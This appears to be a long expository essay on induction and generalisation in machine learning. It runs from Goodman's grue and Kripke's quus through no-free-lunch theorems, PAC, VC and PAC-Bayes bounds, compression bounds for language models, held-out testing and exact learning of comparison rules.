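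Goodman introduced a partner for "grue", *bleen*, to answer the common first objection that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a date. A thing is bleen if it is blue and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is green and nobody does. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define our word "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". The nineteen-number case has the same symmetry. We defined f2 as f1 plus a product of three factors, but one could equally start from f2 and define f1 as f2 minus that product.

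Goodman adds that "continue the pattern" does not pick out one of the fitting functions, because each of them continues some pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that even if someone assured us that induction was justified, we still wouldn't know how to do it. Goodman's own solution was that a word's fitness for making predictions depends on how often people have used it for that purpose. "Green" has a long record of such use, while "grue" has none. This may well describe our practice correctly, but it relies on the history of a language, which isn't a property of the emeralds.

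### Kripke's quus

An emerald dug up in 2030 will have a colour, so one can wait and see. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) concerns a case where it is unclear what one would be waiting for. Suppose that somebody has never added numbers as large as 57, and is now asked for 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic objects that, going by what they meant by "plus" in the past, they should have said 5. Perhaps they had always meant *quus*:

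x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, every sum they have done fits both addition and quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 20 and 30, both functions give 50, but for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If the numbers start at 0, there are 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs below the threshold, and a network trained on all of them would score perfectly on those pairs whether it had learned addition or quus.

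The person will protest that they never had any such thing in mind and were following a method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting the combined heap. The sceptic replies that the person has only ever counted finitely many heaps, so the same question arises about "count" as about "plus". The person might appeal instead to how they are disposed to answer. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that what someone would say is not the same as what they ought to say given what they meant.

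Hume and Goodman ask which prediction we are entitled to make about a fact that exists independently of us, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what makes one function the target in the first place. According to the sceptic, if the person who wrote the three pairs in the nineteen-number case had never thought about x = 0, nothing they had written or done before would settle which function the pairs came from, so they could not tell us.

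This claim is much stronger than the counting result, which one can accept without it. Kripke did not present it as his own view, and many readers of Wittgenstein deny that he held it. The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein depends on a community whose members agree in their answers and correct anyone who says 5.

### Is it fair to weigh all targets equally?

Most criticism of Wolpert's theorems has been about their averaging over all possible targets. If every target is equally likely, no method can predict the output at an input outside the training set better than chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Rao and colleagues (1995) considered learning impossible by definition in such a world. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning has a chance only if we exclude artificial cases. On this view, the theorems show only that all methods perform equally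 well when learning is impossible.

Wolpert answers that he never believed all targets to be equally likely. The uniform average is a tool for comparing methods by giving every target equal weight. He adds that rejecting the uniform distribution doesn't by itself favour any method, since as many non-uniform distributions favour method A over method B as favour B over A. Anyone who uses a method must therefore show that the real distribution of targets suits it.

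Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting distributions equally repeats the contested step one level up. They see no reason to think that learning problems are drawn from any distribution, let alone a uniform one, and they put the burden of proof on Wolpert. This seems right as a criticism of the claim that all algorithms are equivalent.

But it doesn't show that the data can serve as the standard. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves endorse a weaker theorem that involves no averaging, which says that any method that takes only data as its input does badly in some situation where another such method does well. Some methods can still be better than others. They cite Gordon Belot's results on predicting sequences, in which every method can be improved on by another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no method is best. The argument at the start of this section requires even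 less. Its second premise is only that a rival function exists for each output, which is true however improbable one thinks the rival is.

Another possible answer is that learning has worked so far. *Limitations* argues that learning would be impossible in a random world, and that because we can learn, the world cannot be random. This is reasonable as a claim about the problems people have already met, but expecting the same of the next problem relies on the inference from past to future that Hume questioned.

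### Errors on inputs already seen

Wolpert measures error only on inputs outside the training set, whereas the true risk also covers inputs the learner has already seen. If f1 is the target and the wheel is fair, f2 has a true risk of 16/19 but an error of 16/16 off the training set. Baxter (1999) objects that Wolpert's theorem applies only when the training and test distributions do not overlap, and that this case has little relevance to machine learning.

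The difference between the two kinds of error matters on a wheel with nineteen numbers, where a method can lower its true risk just by storing answers, but it nearly vanishes when inputs seldom repeat. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of inputs made of 40 yes-or-no features, with every combination equally likely. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, so with fewer than a million training examples the two kinds of error differ on average by less than about one in a million. For photographs, where exact repeats are rarer still, it hardly matters which kind of error we use. So we cannot dismiss the theorems by objecting that they use the wrong one.

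### Guarantees relative to a model

How can there be a mathematical theory of learning at all, if no method is better than its opposite? Sterkenburg and Grünwald's answer is that many standard methods take two inputs. The user supplies data and also a *model*, which in this setting is a hypothesis class. The method then picks, say, the function in the class with the fewest errors on the training set. If the class has |F| members and the n examples are i.i.d., the expected true risk of the chosen function exceeds that of the best member by at most

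√(ln |F| / 2n).

With 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.019. If the best function errs on 5% of fresh examples, the one with the fewest training errors will err on less than 7% on average. The opposite method, which picks the function with the most training errors, comes equally close to the error rate of the worst function in the class. Anyone who has put some thought into choosing the class would prefer one method to the other, and the guarantee holds whatever distribution the examples come from.

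Yet by Wolpert's theorem the two methods do equally well on average over all targets. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only how close a method gets to the best function in the class, not how accurate that function is. If there are two labels and all targets are equally likely, then in a large input space practically every function in a class of this size errs on about half of fresh examples. The best and worst functions therefore have almost the same error rate, so it makes almost no difference which of them a method approaches.

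Wolpert also objects that results of this type hold the target fixed and average over the training sets it might have produced, whereas a practitioner has one known training set and an unknown target. Converting one kind of result into the other requires an assumption about which targets are likely. This objection does not defeat Sterkenburg and Grünwald's claim, because they never offer the guarantee as a reason to believe in the model. If the user already has reason to think that the class contains a useful function, the theorem turns it into a reason to trust the function the method chooses. The initial reason must come from elsewhere, and asking for it leads back to the general problem of induction.

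Justifying induction may be less hopeless than it sounds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's charge that Hume confused two claims, that every induction needs some assumption and that every induction needs the same one. Only the first is plausible. Someone predicting the taste of papayas assumes that colour and softness have something to do with taste, and can defend this with facts about ripening, without taking a view on whether nature is uniform. Those facts rest on earlier inductions with assumptions of their own, so the demand for justification moves back a step and never quite goes away, but at each step a botanist might be able to investigate the assumption.

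In *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, Spelda and Stritecky try to extend this local approach to neural networks. They identify the same difficulty, that one training set supports many learnable generalisations, and look for a justification in facts about the particular domain instead of a universal preference for simplicity. They concede that those facts become unstable when examples are not i.i.d. from a fixed distribution, and turn to Gerhard Schurz's work on *meta-induction*, or choosing among methods by their record of successful predictions. Meta-induction is justified as the optimal way to choose among the available methods, though all of those methods could still fail. Schurz defends it against Wolpert in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*.

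Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that neural networks are an awkward case for them too. A large network can represent practically any continuous function, so naming its hypothesis class rules out very little. Most of the preference for some functions over others comes from the training algorithm, and nobody states that preference in advance as a model that others could examine.

### What a standard has to add

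The training set alone therefore cannot justify calling an output at a blank input correct. In the nineteen-number case, this applies to 0 as much as to 9, however strange 9 may look. Nor is it enough to defend a learned function by saying that it simply follows the data, as people often do, because f2 follows the data too.

Some answers can still be better than others. If a straight line modulo 19 produced the three pairs, then f(0) = 0 follows by algebra. The argument is compatible with making this assumption, assuming a distribution over inputs, preferring short formulas, or asking the person who wrote the pairs down. People can use evidence from outside the training set to argue about whether each of these is reasonable, but they have to say which one they are using.

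## Correct on average: low error on fresh examples

Machine learning researchers mostly judge functions by how often they are wrong. A learned function *generalises well* if its true risk is low. A function can meet this standard and still be wrong on some inputs. For example, if the wheel is fair and f1 is the target, a function that differs from f1 only at 0 has a true risk of 1/19, or about 5%.

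The i.i.d. assumption links the inputs already seen to those still to come, which the training set alone does not do. We can't tell from the pairs f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 how the inputs 4, 8 and 11 were chosen. If a wheel produced them, the same wheel will produce the next input, so we have some reason to trust a function that has done well so far. We have no such reason if somebody picked them because f1 and f2 agree there. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the assumption as a substantial one about the uniformity of nature.

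People can make the examples independent by drawing them at random from a collection. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that independence depends on how one draws from the collection, not on what it contains, so random draws from a thousand near-identical photographs are still independent. Random sampling does not ensure that the inputs that arrive after training come from the same collection.

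### A limit on the true risk

Suppose a learner fixes a finite class H before seeing any data, then returns a member of H that fits m i.i.d. examples. How high can that function's true risk be?

Take one function in H with a true risk above ε. It gets a single fresh example right with probability below 1 − ε. Since the draws are independent and all come from one distribution, we can multiply, and the probability that it gets all m right is below

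(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm).

H contains at most |H| such functions. The probability that at least one of them fits the data is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H| · exp(−εm). If we set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε, we get

ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits the m examples has true risk at most ε. For example, a function that errs on a tenth of inputs fits 100 random examples with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. Even if 361 functions were that bad, the chance that at least one of them would fit all 100 examples would be under 1%.

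Here is the limit for the nineteen-number case with δ = 0.05. The wheel can land on the same number more than once.

| Class | Functions | Limit | 3 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax + b, modulo 19 | 361 | 8.9/m | 2.96 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Cubics, modulo 19 | 130,321 | 14.8/m | 4.92 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| All functions | 19¹⁹ | 58.9/m | 19.6 | 2.95 | 0.59 |

No probability exceeds 1, so the limits for three draws are useless. Such limits are usually called *vacuous*. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines a vacuous upper limit as one so high that it offers no practical insight, such as an error rate above 100%.

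The limit in the last row is informative, even though a learner with no preference among functions can predict nothing about unseen inputs, because the true risk also counts inputs already seen. After 100 spins, there is a 92% chance that all nineteen numbers have come up. With 40 yes-or-no features and two labels, inputs seldom repeat, and the limit for the class of all functions stays vacuous until the learner has about 760 billion examples.

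The limit is also very loose. Two different linear functions modulo 19 agree on at most one number, so if the target is linear, any other linear function has a true risk of at least 18/19. Two draws that land on different numbers are enough to identify the target, but the formula requires ten to rule out the alternatives. This is because it holds for any class of 361 functions, any target and any distribution, and doesn't use the fact that these functions are linear.

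### An equally small class around f2

Adding x³ − 4x² to every linear function gives the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, modulo 19, which contains f2. This class also has 361 members, so its limit is 8.9/m, the same as for the linear class. If three draws give 4, 8 and 11, each class has a member that fits, and the formula gives no reason to prefer f1.

More data would separate these two classes. If the target is f1, no member of the new class matches it on more than three numbers, so after 100 spins none of them will fit and the training error will be high. Ebtekar and colleagues call this *underfitting*, and the linear class underfits in the same way if the target is f2. One could combine both classes and use the data to choose between them, which gives a limit of 9.6/m. But one can shift the linear class in 19¹⁷ different ways, and together the shifted classes contain every function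 on the wheel, so admitting them all raises the limit back to the 58.9/m in the last row. Someone therefore has to exclude most of them, and the limit can't be used to decide which.

The learner must also choose the class before seeing the examples. Suppose somebody trains a lookup table on 100 different photographs of cars and bicycles, then defines H as containing only that table. With |H| = 1 the formula gives 3%, though the table does no better than its default answer on new photographs. The formula doesn't apply because its derivation multiplies probabilities for a function that does not depend on the examples drawn, and the table was built from them.

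### Uniform convergence and VC dimension

A perfect fit is often impossible when labels are noisy. *Uniform convergence* covers the general case. A class H has this property if, for any ε and δ above zero, some sample size m is large enough that, whatever the distribution,

P[ |true risk of h − training error of h| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The condition must hold for every h at once because the learner picks its function after looking at the sample. For a finite class, a similar calculation gives ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m). For the linear class after 100 draws, ε is about 0.22, more than twice the limit for a perfect fit. Halving ε takes four times as many examples.

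Counting functions does not work for an infinite class. A rule such as "tasty if the softness is above t" gives infinitely many functions, one for each t, yet it is not very flexible. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures flexibility instead. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of putting two labels on them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The softness rule shatters any single papaya. It does not shatter two, because no threshold makes the firmer one tasty and the softer one not, so its VC dimension is 1. Straight lines that divide papayas by colour and softness have a VC dimension of 3. (The number of adjustable quantities is not a reliable guide. The rule "tasty if sin(ax) is positive" has only one, and its VC dimension is infinite.)

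Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that, for problems with two labels, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The gap between true risk and training error then shrinks roughly as √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of training examples. Several simplicity rules for choosing a class draw on this theorem.

Shifting a class also leaves its VC dimension unchanged. Ebtekar and colleagues shift any class of two-label functions by choosing another function g, however complex, and reversing each member's answer wherever g gives the label 1. They show that related measures of the class's size are unchanged too, and conclude that no binary classifier is inherently simple and that only the flexibility of its class matters.

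Neural networks have a very large VC dimension, typically at least their number of weights. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used 55,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. A first layer of only 72 units has 72 × 784 = 56,448 weights, more than the number of images, so the guarantee is vacuous. The experiments with random labels are further evidence that the dimension is this large, since a class that can fit any labelling of its training images shatters them.

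### Limits for one trained network

A guarantee for the whole class has to cover its worst members, including networks that have memorised random labels. A limit that depends on the particular network training produced might be tighter.

We can adapt the derivation above to do this. It divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among the functions in H, but we can divide it unequally by giving each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that sum to 1. The limit for a function that fits then becomes (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m, so functions with more weight get lower limits. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the earlier formula.

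The learner who started with half the weight on f1 was almost certain, after three examples, that f(0) = 0. With the same weight, the new limit for f1 is 3.7/m, which is 1.23 after three draws and vacuous because it exceeds 1. The learner's certainty is only as reliable as the starting weights, whereas the limit holds even if the learner gave the target almost no weight, although a badly chosen P makes it loose.

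*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this to infinite classes. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They apply to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it classifies an input. The user fixes another distribution P, the prior, before seeing the data, and may choose Q afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(training error of Q ‖ true risk of Q) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

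KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. It compares two error rates on the left and the distributions of weights on the right.

Dziugaite and Roy centred P on the random initial weights and Q close to the trained weights. They suspected that gradient descent finds weights surrounded by many others that work equally well. If they were right, the weights need little precision, so Q can be broad and KL(Q ‖ P) stays small. They adjusted Q by gradient descent to make the bound as low as possible. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The table gives results for two networks trained on the true labels and one trained on random labels.

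| Network | Weights | Test error | Test error of Q | PAC-Bayes limit | Upper estimate of VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 26 million |
| Two layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% | 187 million |
| One layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous | 26 million |

For the first network, KL(Q ‖ P) was 5,144. Dividing by the 55,000 images gives about 0.094, and the highest true risk within that distance of the network's 2.8% training error is 16.1%. For random labels the divergence was 201,131, which is far too large to give a useful bound with that many images.

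This is an improvement on agreement with the data, which is about the same for true and random labels. But 16% is several times Q's error on test images, and it applies to the noisy network rather than the one people would use.

### Compressing language models

Description length gives another way to choose the weights P(h). If a function takes C bits to write down in a code chosen in advance, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. A function that compresses to 1,000 bits and fits 10,000 examples has a true risk of at most about 7%, however many parameters the network had before compression.

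Lotfi and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a text. They trained the smallest version, which has 124 million weights, by adjusting a much smaller set of numbers that determined every change from the random starting weights. They then rounded and compressed those numbers. They counted each whole document as one example because tokens within a document are not independent. Their bound put the error rate of the model's first guess at the next token at no more than 96.41%, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

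The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. A normally trained version predicted held-out text much better, at 4.35 bits per token against 10.53 for the compressed model, but its bound was vacuous and so worse than the compressed model's.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) replaced the assumption of independent examples with a result about sequences in which each token depends on those before it. This let them count every token as an example. They cut the weights of LLaMA 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, to about two bits each and evaluated the models on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

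| Model | Limit on the error of the first guess |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, documents as examples | 96.41% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, tokens as examples | 74.82% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 47.50% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | 58.26% |

The largest model predicts best but has a looser error bound than the model with 7 billion weights. At two bits per weight, the smaller model takes up about 14 billion bits and the larger 140 billion. In the square-root form of the bound, which allows for training errors, these sizes add roughly 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

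In these limits, "fresh" examples are new next tokens drawn after passages already in the data, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can plausibly follow a given passage, especially at the start of a sentence, so copying the recorded ones would not be enough. They also estimated the quantity they bound for several sizes of GPT-2 and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but a correlation across a few models of one family is weaker than a guaranteed limit on errors in new text.

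*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the description of a model by recording how it learned instead of its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts using a random number generator that anyone can rerun, and a teacher model picks which one the student trains on next. The description only has to record the picks, which take almost no space when student and teacher already agree, so a model that has learned little has a short description however large it is. For language models trained with a good balance of model size and data, the method needs about one bit per weight. For models with a billion or more weights, the resulting limits on error are tighter than those from four-bit rounding, even assuming the rounding does no damage, and they improve as the models grow. The limits apply to the student, which is an approximate copy of the teacher.

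Other work goes beyond predicting text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that further training makes to a language model, since anyone decoding the description has the original model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that grade other models' answers.

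### Do such measures track generalisation?

A limit can be far too high and still rank networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying the depth, width, learning rate and other settings. They computed over 40 measures for each, many taken from bounds like those above, and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the generalisation gap. Several measures based on the size of the weights ranked the networks the wrong way round. Measures in the PAC-Bayes style, which depend on how much a network's weights can be randomly disturbed before its training error rises, were among the better ones.

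Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raised a more basic problem in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They observed that some published bounds grow as the training set gets larger, although test error falls. They also built cases where uniform convergence fails to explain generalisation even when only the functions that training might return are considered.

In one of these cases, the inputs lie on two spheres in a 1,000-dimensional space, one slightly larger than the other, and the label records which sphere. A trained network is right on nearly all fresh points. Moving each training point to the matching place on the other sphere and switching its label gives a new set, and the network gets every point in it wrong. By symmetry, this new set is as likely to be drawn as the original. So for a typical sample, a network trained on the swapped version has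 a low true risk but a 100% error on the sample itself. Any guarantee that covers every function at once must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1 between true risk and error on the sample.

Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the network's error is much higher on the mirrored sample than on fresh examples. This difference is harmless, since overfitting means having lower error on the sample. The construction therefore cannot rule out a one-sided guarantee, which would only limit how far a function's error on the sample can fall below its error on fresh examples. But they also prove that one-sided uniform convergence can fail in a case of linear regression with very many dimensions, even though learning succeeds there.

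In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) proved that, for networks with many more weights than examples, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function can be close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. The nineteen-number case illustrates the problem. Suppose training on the three pairs returns f1. Its true risk is 0 if the target is f1 and 16/19 if the target is f2. A formula that uses only the pairs and f1 gives the same number for both targets. If that number is 0.84, it is far too high for the first target, and if it is 0, it is not a valid upper bound for the second.

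Letting the formula depend on the learning algorithm as well does not remove the difficulty. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns some distributions well, no bound for it can be close to the true risk on all of them. A bound can still be tight on the distributions its author had in mind. I think the results for digits and text are also best read this way, as evidence that P suited those data and not as a general method of certifying networks.

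### Setting examples aside

Holding out some labelled examples gives a much tighter limit on true risk with much less theory. If n examples play no part in training, the finished network doesn't depend on them, so we can treat it as the only member of the class. Then ln|H| is zero, and the derivation at the start of this section still applies. If the network makes no errors on the n examples, its true risk is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If it makes some errors, its true risk exceeds its test error by at most √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), which is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

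Neither formula contains the number of weights. The term ln|H| was needed because the same examples were used to choose a function and to judge it. For the noisy digit classifiers, Dziugaite and Roy got error limits of about 3% from held-out images, compared with 16% to 22% from the training images.

Reserved examples can also help choose between networks. If somebody trains 1,000 networks and picks the one with the lowest error on 10,000 reserved examples, the class has 1,000 members, and the margin grows only from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. Ebtekar and colleagues mention this as a way of making any class effectively small. But the formula applies only if all the networks exist before anyone looks at the scores. Somebody who keeps adjusting a network in response to its last score is gradually training on the reserved examples.

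Cross-validation avoids giving up so much training data. In the ten-part version, one splits the data into ten parts and trains ten times, each time on nine parts, and tests on the part left out. Every example is used for both training and testing, but never in the same run. A lookup table fails this test because it never contains the examples it is tested on. However, the average score describes ten networks trained on slightly less data than the final network, which is not itself tested. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error over possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the function fitted to the data in hand.

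It can also fail to separate f1 from f2. Fitting a line modulo 19 to any two of the three pairs gives f1, which predicts the third correctly. Fitting a and b in x³ − 4x² + ax + b to the same two pairs gives f2, which also predicts the third correctly, so both methods get a perfect score. But the term x³ − 4x² came from a formula built to pass through all three pairs, so none of them was really held out. A fresh spin of the wheel would expose the wrong method with probability 16/19.

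Researchers still pursue limits on error based on training data, partly because a good test score does not explain why a network generalises, and partly because labelled examples can be scarce. Held-out examples are much better evidence of whether a particular network can be trusted on average. They depend on the same i.i.d. assumption, though, and measure only average error. A network that makes no errors on 10,000 held-out examples may still be wrong every time on a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000, because more than a third of test sets that size contain no such inputs.

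## Correct on every input: exact learning

A function that adds numbers correctly on all but one input in 10,000 has a low average error, but it has not learned addition. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that tasks with definite rules, such as arithmetic and logic, need a stricter standard called *exact learning*, which requires the function to be right on every input. They take the term from Dana Angluin, who set out a theory of it in 1988.

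### The worst input instead of the average one

The true risk averages a function's errors over the distribution of inputs. György and colleagues take the largest error at any single input instead:

worst-case error of f = max over x of P[f(x) ≠ y, given x].

If there are infinitely many inputs, the error may have no largest value, and the worst-case error is then the supremum. When each input has one correct label, the worst-case error is 0 if f equals the target function everywhere and 1 if f makes even one mistake.

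This equals the highest true risk that f could have on any distribution of inputs. The true risk is an average of the errors at single inputs, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that value on a distribution that always delivers the worst input. For example, if f1 is the target, a function that is wrong only at 0 has a true risk of 1/19 on the fair wheel, but of 1 on a wheel that carries only 0. So exact learning amounts to being right out of distribution, whatever the new distribution is.

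György and colleagues give two practical reasons for requiring correctness on every input. The developers of a general-purpose system don't know what inputs its users will send, so they have no distribution to average over. And even a very unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic.

### "At least" or "greater than"

How far apart the two standards are is clearest in an example from the same paper. Each input is a pair of whole numbers, written with m binary digits each, and the label is 1 or 0. There are two candidate rules:

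- "at least": the label is 1 if left ≥ right;
- "greater than": the label is 1 if left > right.

With m = 10, both numbers run from 0 to 1,023, and an input has d = 20 digits. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, as in (5, 5). This happens for 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or one in 1,024. A learner that picks the wrong rule has a true risk of about 0.1%, yet it is wrong on every equal pair.

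The problem is otherwise easy. Each rule gives the label 1 to about half the inputs. Both are *linear classifiers*, which multiply each digit by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. If the weights are 512, 256, 128 and so on for the left number, and the negatives of these for the right, the total is the left number minus the right. "At least" gives the label 1 when this total is 0 or more, and "greater than" when it is 1 or more.

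How many random examples does a learner need to tell the rules apart? If none of the examples is an equal pair, both rules would have given them the same labels, so the learner returns the same function whichever rule is the target. That function is wrong for at least one of them. The probability that n examples include no equal pair is

(1 − 1/1,024)ⁿ ≥ 1 − n/1,024,

which is more than 1/2 if n is below 512. The learner's probabilities of failing on the two rules must add up to at least this much, so one of them is at least 1/4. This holds for every learner, however clever. The general theorem replaces 1/1,024 by the probability p that two candidate functions disagree on a random input, and the number of examples needed is then at least 1/(2p).

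| Digits per number | Share of equal pairs | Random examples needed, at least | Chance that 10,000 test examples include no equal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 512 | 0.006% |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 32,768 | 86% |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion | 99.9998% |

As the numbers get longer, the wrong rule scores better by the average standard and becomes harder to expose. Every pair is equally likely, but pairs of equal numbers are too rare for a sample of reasonable size to contain one. The failure therefore doesn't come from a gap in the training distribution, which people often blame when a network fails on unusual inputs.

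### The price of having no preferences

The theorem shows that every learner fails on one of the two rules, but not which one. A learner that ignores its data and always returns "at least" makes no errors if that rule is the target. György and colleagues therefore prove a second result for a particular target and learners with certain symmetries.

If we swap the two numbers in every example labelled by "at least" and reverse each label, we get examples labelled by "greater than". The pair (7, 3) with label 1 becomes (3, 7) with label 0, and (5, 5) with label 1 becomes (5, 5) with label 0. Suppose that a learner treats both labels alike and all orderings of the input digits alike. Altering its training data in this way then changes the function it returns in the same way, so it is exactly as likely to fail on "at least" as on "greater than". With fewer than 512 random examples, it fails on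 one of them with probability at least 1/4, so it fails on each with at least that probability.

Ordinary fully connected networks trained by gradient descent have both symmetries if their random starting weights favour neither label. A transformer distinguishes the positions of its inputs, so swapping the two numbers is not a symmetry for it. But it treats the symbols 0 and 1 alike before training, so we can exchange those instead. This turns each number a into 1,023 − a, which reverses the order of any two numbers. Reversing the labels as well then turns "at least" into "greater than", as before.

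A learner needs extra examples for each preference it lacks, because it must rule out the mirror images of the target. A designer can avoid needing those examples by building in a preference, but only by deciding in advance which mirror image is more likely.

### Chosen examples

The bound of 512 applies to pairs drawn uniformly at random. If somebody chooses the examples, the single labelled pair (5, 5) is enough for a learner considering only these two rules.

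A *teaching set* is a set of examples chosen so that a particular learner returns exactly the target. György and colleagues construct one for the *maximum-margin classifier*, a learner that separates the two labels with a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For any linear target on inputs with d binary digits, the teaching set needs at most 2d + 2 examples. With twenty digits, that is 42 examples out of more than a million possible inputs. The proof starts from the boundary the learner would draw if it saw every input. Only the inputs nearest to this boundary determine its position, and a standard theorem of geometry shows that d + 1 pairs of them, each with one input from either side, are enough to determine it.

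With one-digit binary numbers, there are only four inputs: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the learner sees (0, 0) and (1, 1) with label 1, and (0, 1) with label 0. The boundary halfway across the widest gap between the labels is parallel to the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it puts (1, 0) on the side of label 1. This is correct because 1 is at least 0, so the learner labels all four inputs correctly after seeing three.

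Random examples work much less well, even for the same learner. György and colleagues drew them only from the inputs nearest to the boundary, and the number needed for exact learning still grew exponentially with m.

A teaching set is made for one learner and may teach another learner a different function. For example, two of the three pairs in the nineteen-number case lead one learner to f1 and another to f2. György and colleagues expect their small teaching set to work very poorly for a neural network with several layers. Whoever chooses the examples must already know the target, so a teaching set is a way to pass on a known function, not to discover one.

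### Questions to a teacher

Angluin's learners can query a teacher. In a *membership query*, the learner picks an input and asks for its label. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete function, and the teacher either confirms that the function is correct or returns an input on which it is wrong.

A single query of either kind settles the comparison problem. The learner can ask about (5, 5), or it can propose "at least" and wait for the teacher to confirm it or reply with an equal pair. A confirmed proposal is right on every input, which no test on a sample can establish. If we replace the teacher's confirmation with a test on random inputs, we can show only that the average error is low, and the proposal may still be wrong on equal pairs.

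These queries need a teacher, meaning someone or something that can answer them. A short program could do this for the comparison of two numbers, but no teacher is available for the nineteen-number case.

### Identifying a language

We can also require exactness without setting a deadline. Mark Gold proposed a model of this in 1967, in which a *language* is a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true language. An adversary presents only strings from the true language, one by one and in any order, but must eventually present every string in it. After each string, the learner names a candidate, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the true language.

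Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an example with two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears, then switch permanently to "all strings". The learner is eventually right in either case, but no fixed number of examples is enough, because the adversary choosing the examples can withhold odd-length strings for arbitrarily long. For the same reason, a learner that correctly guesses "even length" can never confirm it.

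Even this can fail with a longer list. The following proof simplifies one that Kleinberg and Mullainathan present, using integers in place of strings. The candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer a, "all integers from a upwards".

1. The adversary presents 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the learner names "0 upwards". The learner must do so at some point, since that may be the true language.
2. The adversary then presents −1 and carries on upwards from where it had stopped, until the learner names "−1 upwards".
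3. It presents −2, and continues in the same way for ever.

Every integer eventually appears, so the true language is "all integers", but the learner has named something else infinitely often. Gold showed that identification is impossible even for the regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Few lists of languages allow identification, and in 1980 Angluin worked out exactly which ones do.

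### Valid strings without the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept the same adversary but changed the learner's task from naming the language to producing strings that belong to it and that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid and new. They prove that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, including those for which identification is impossible.

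In the example with integers, this is easy. The learner outputs one more than the highest number it has seen, which is valid whichever candidate is true. In the example with strings, it outputs new strings of even length.

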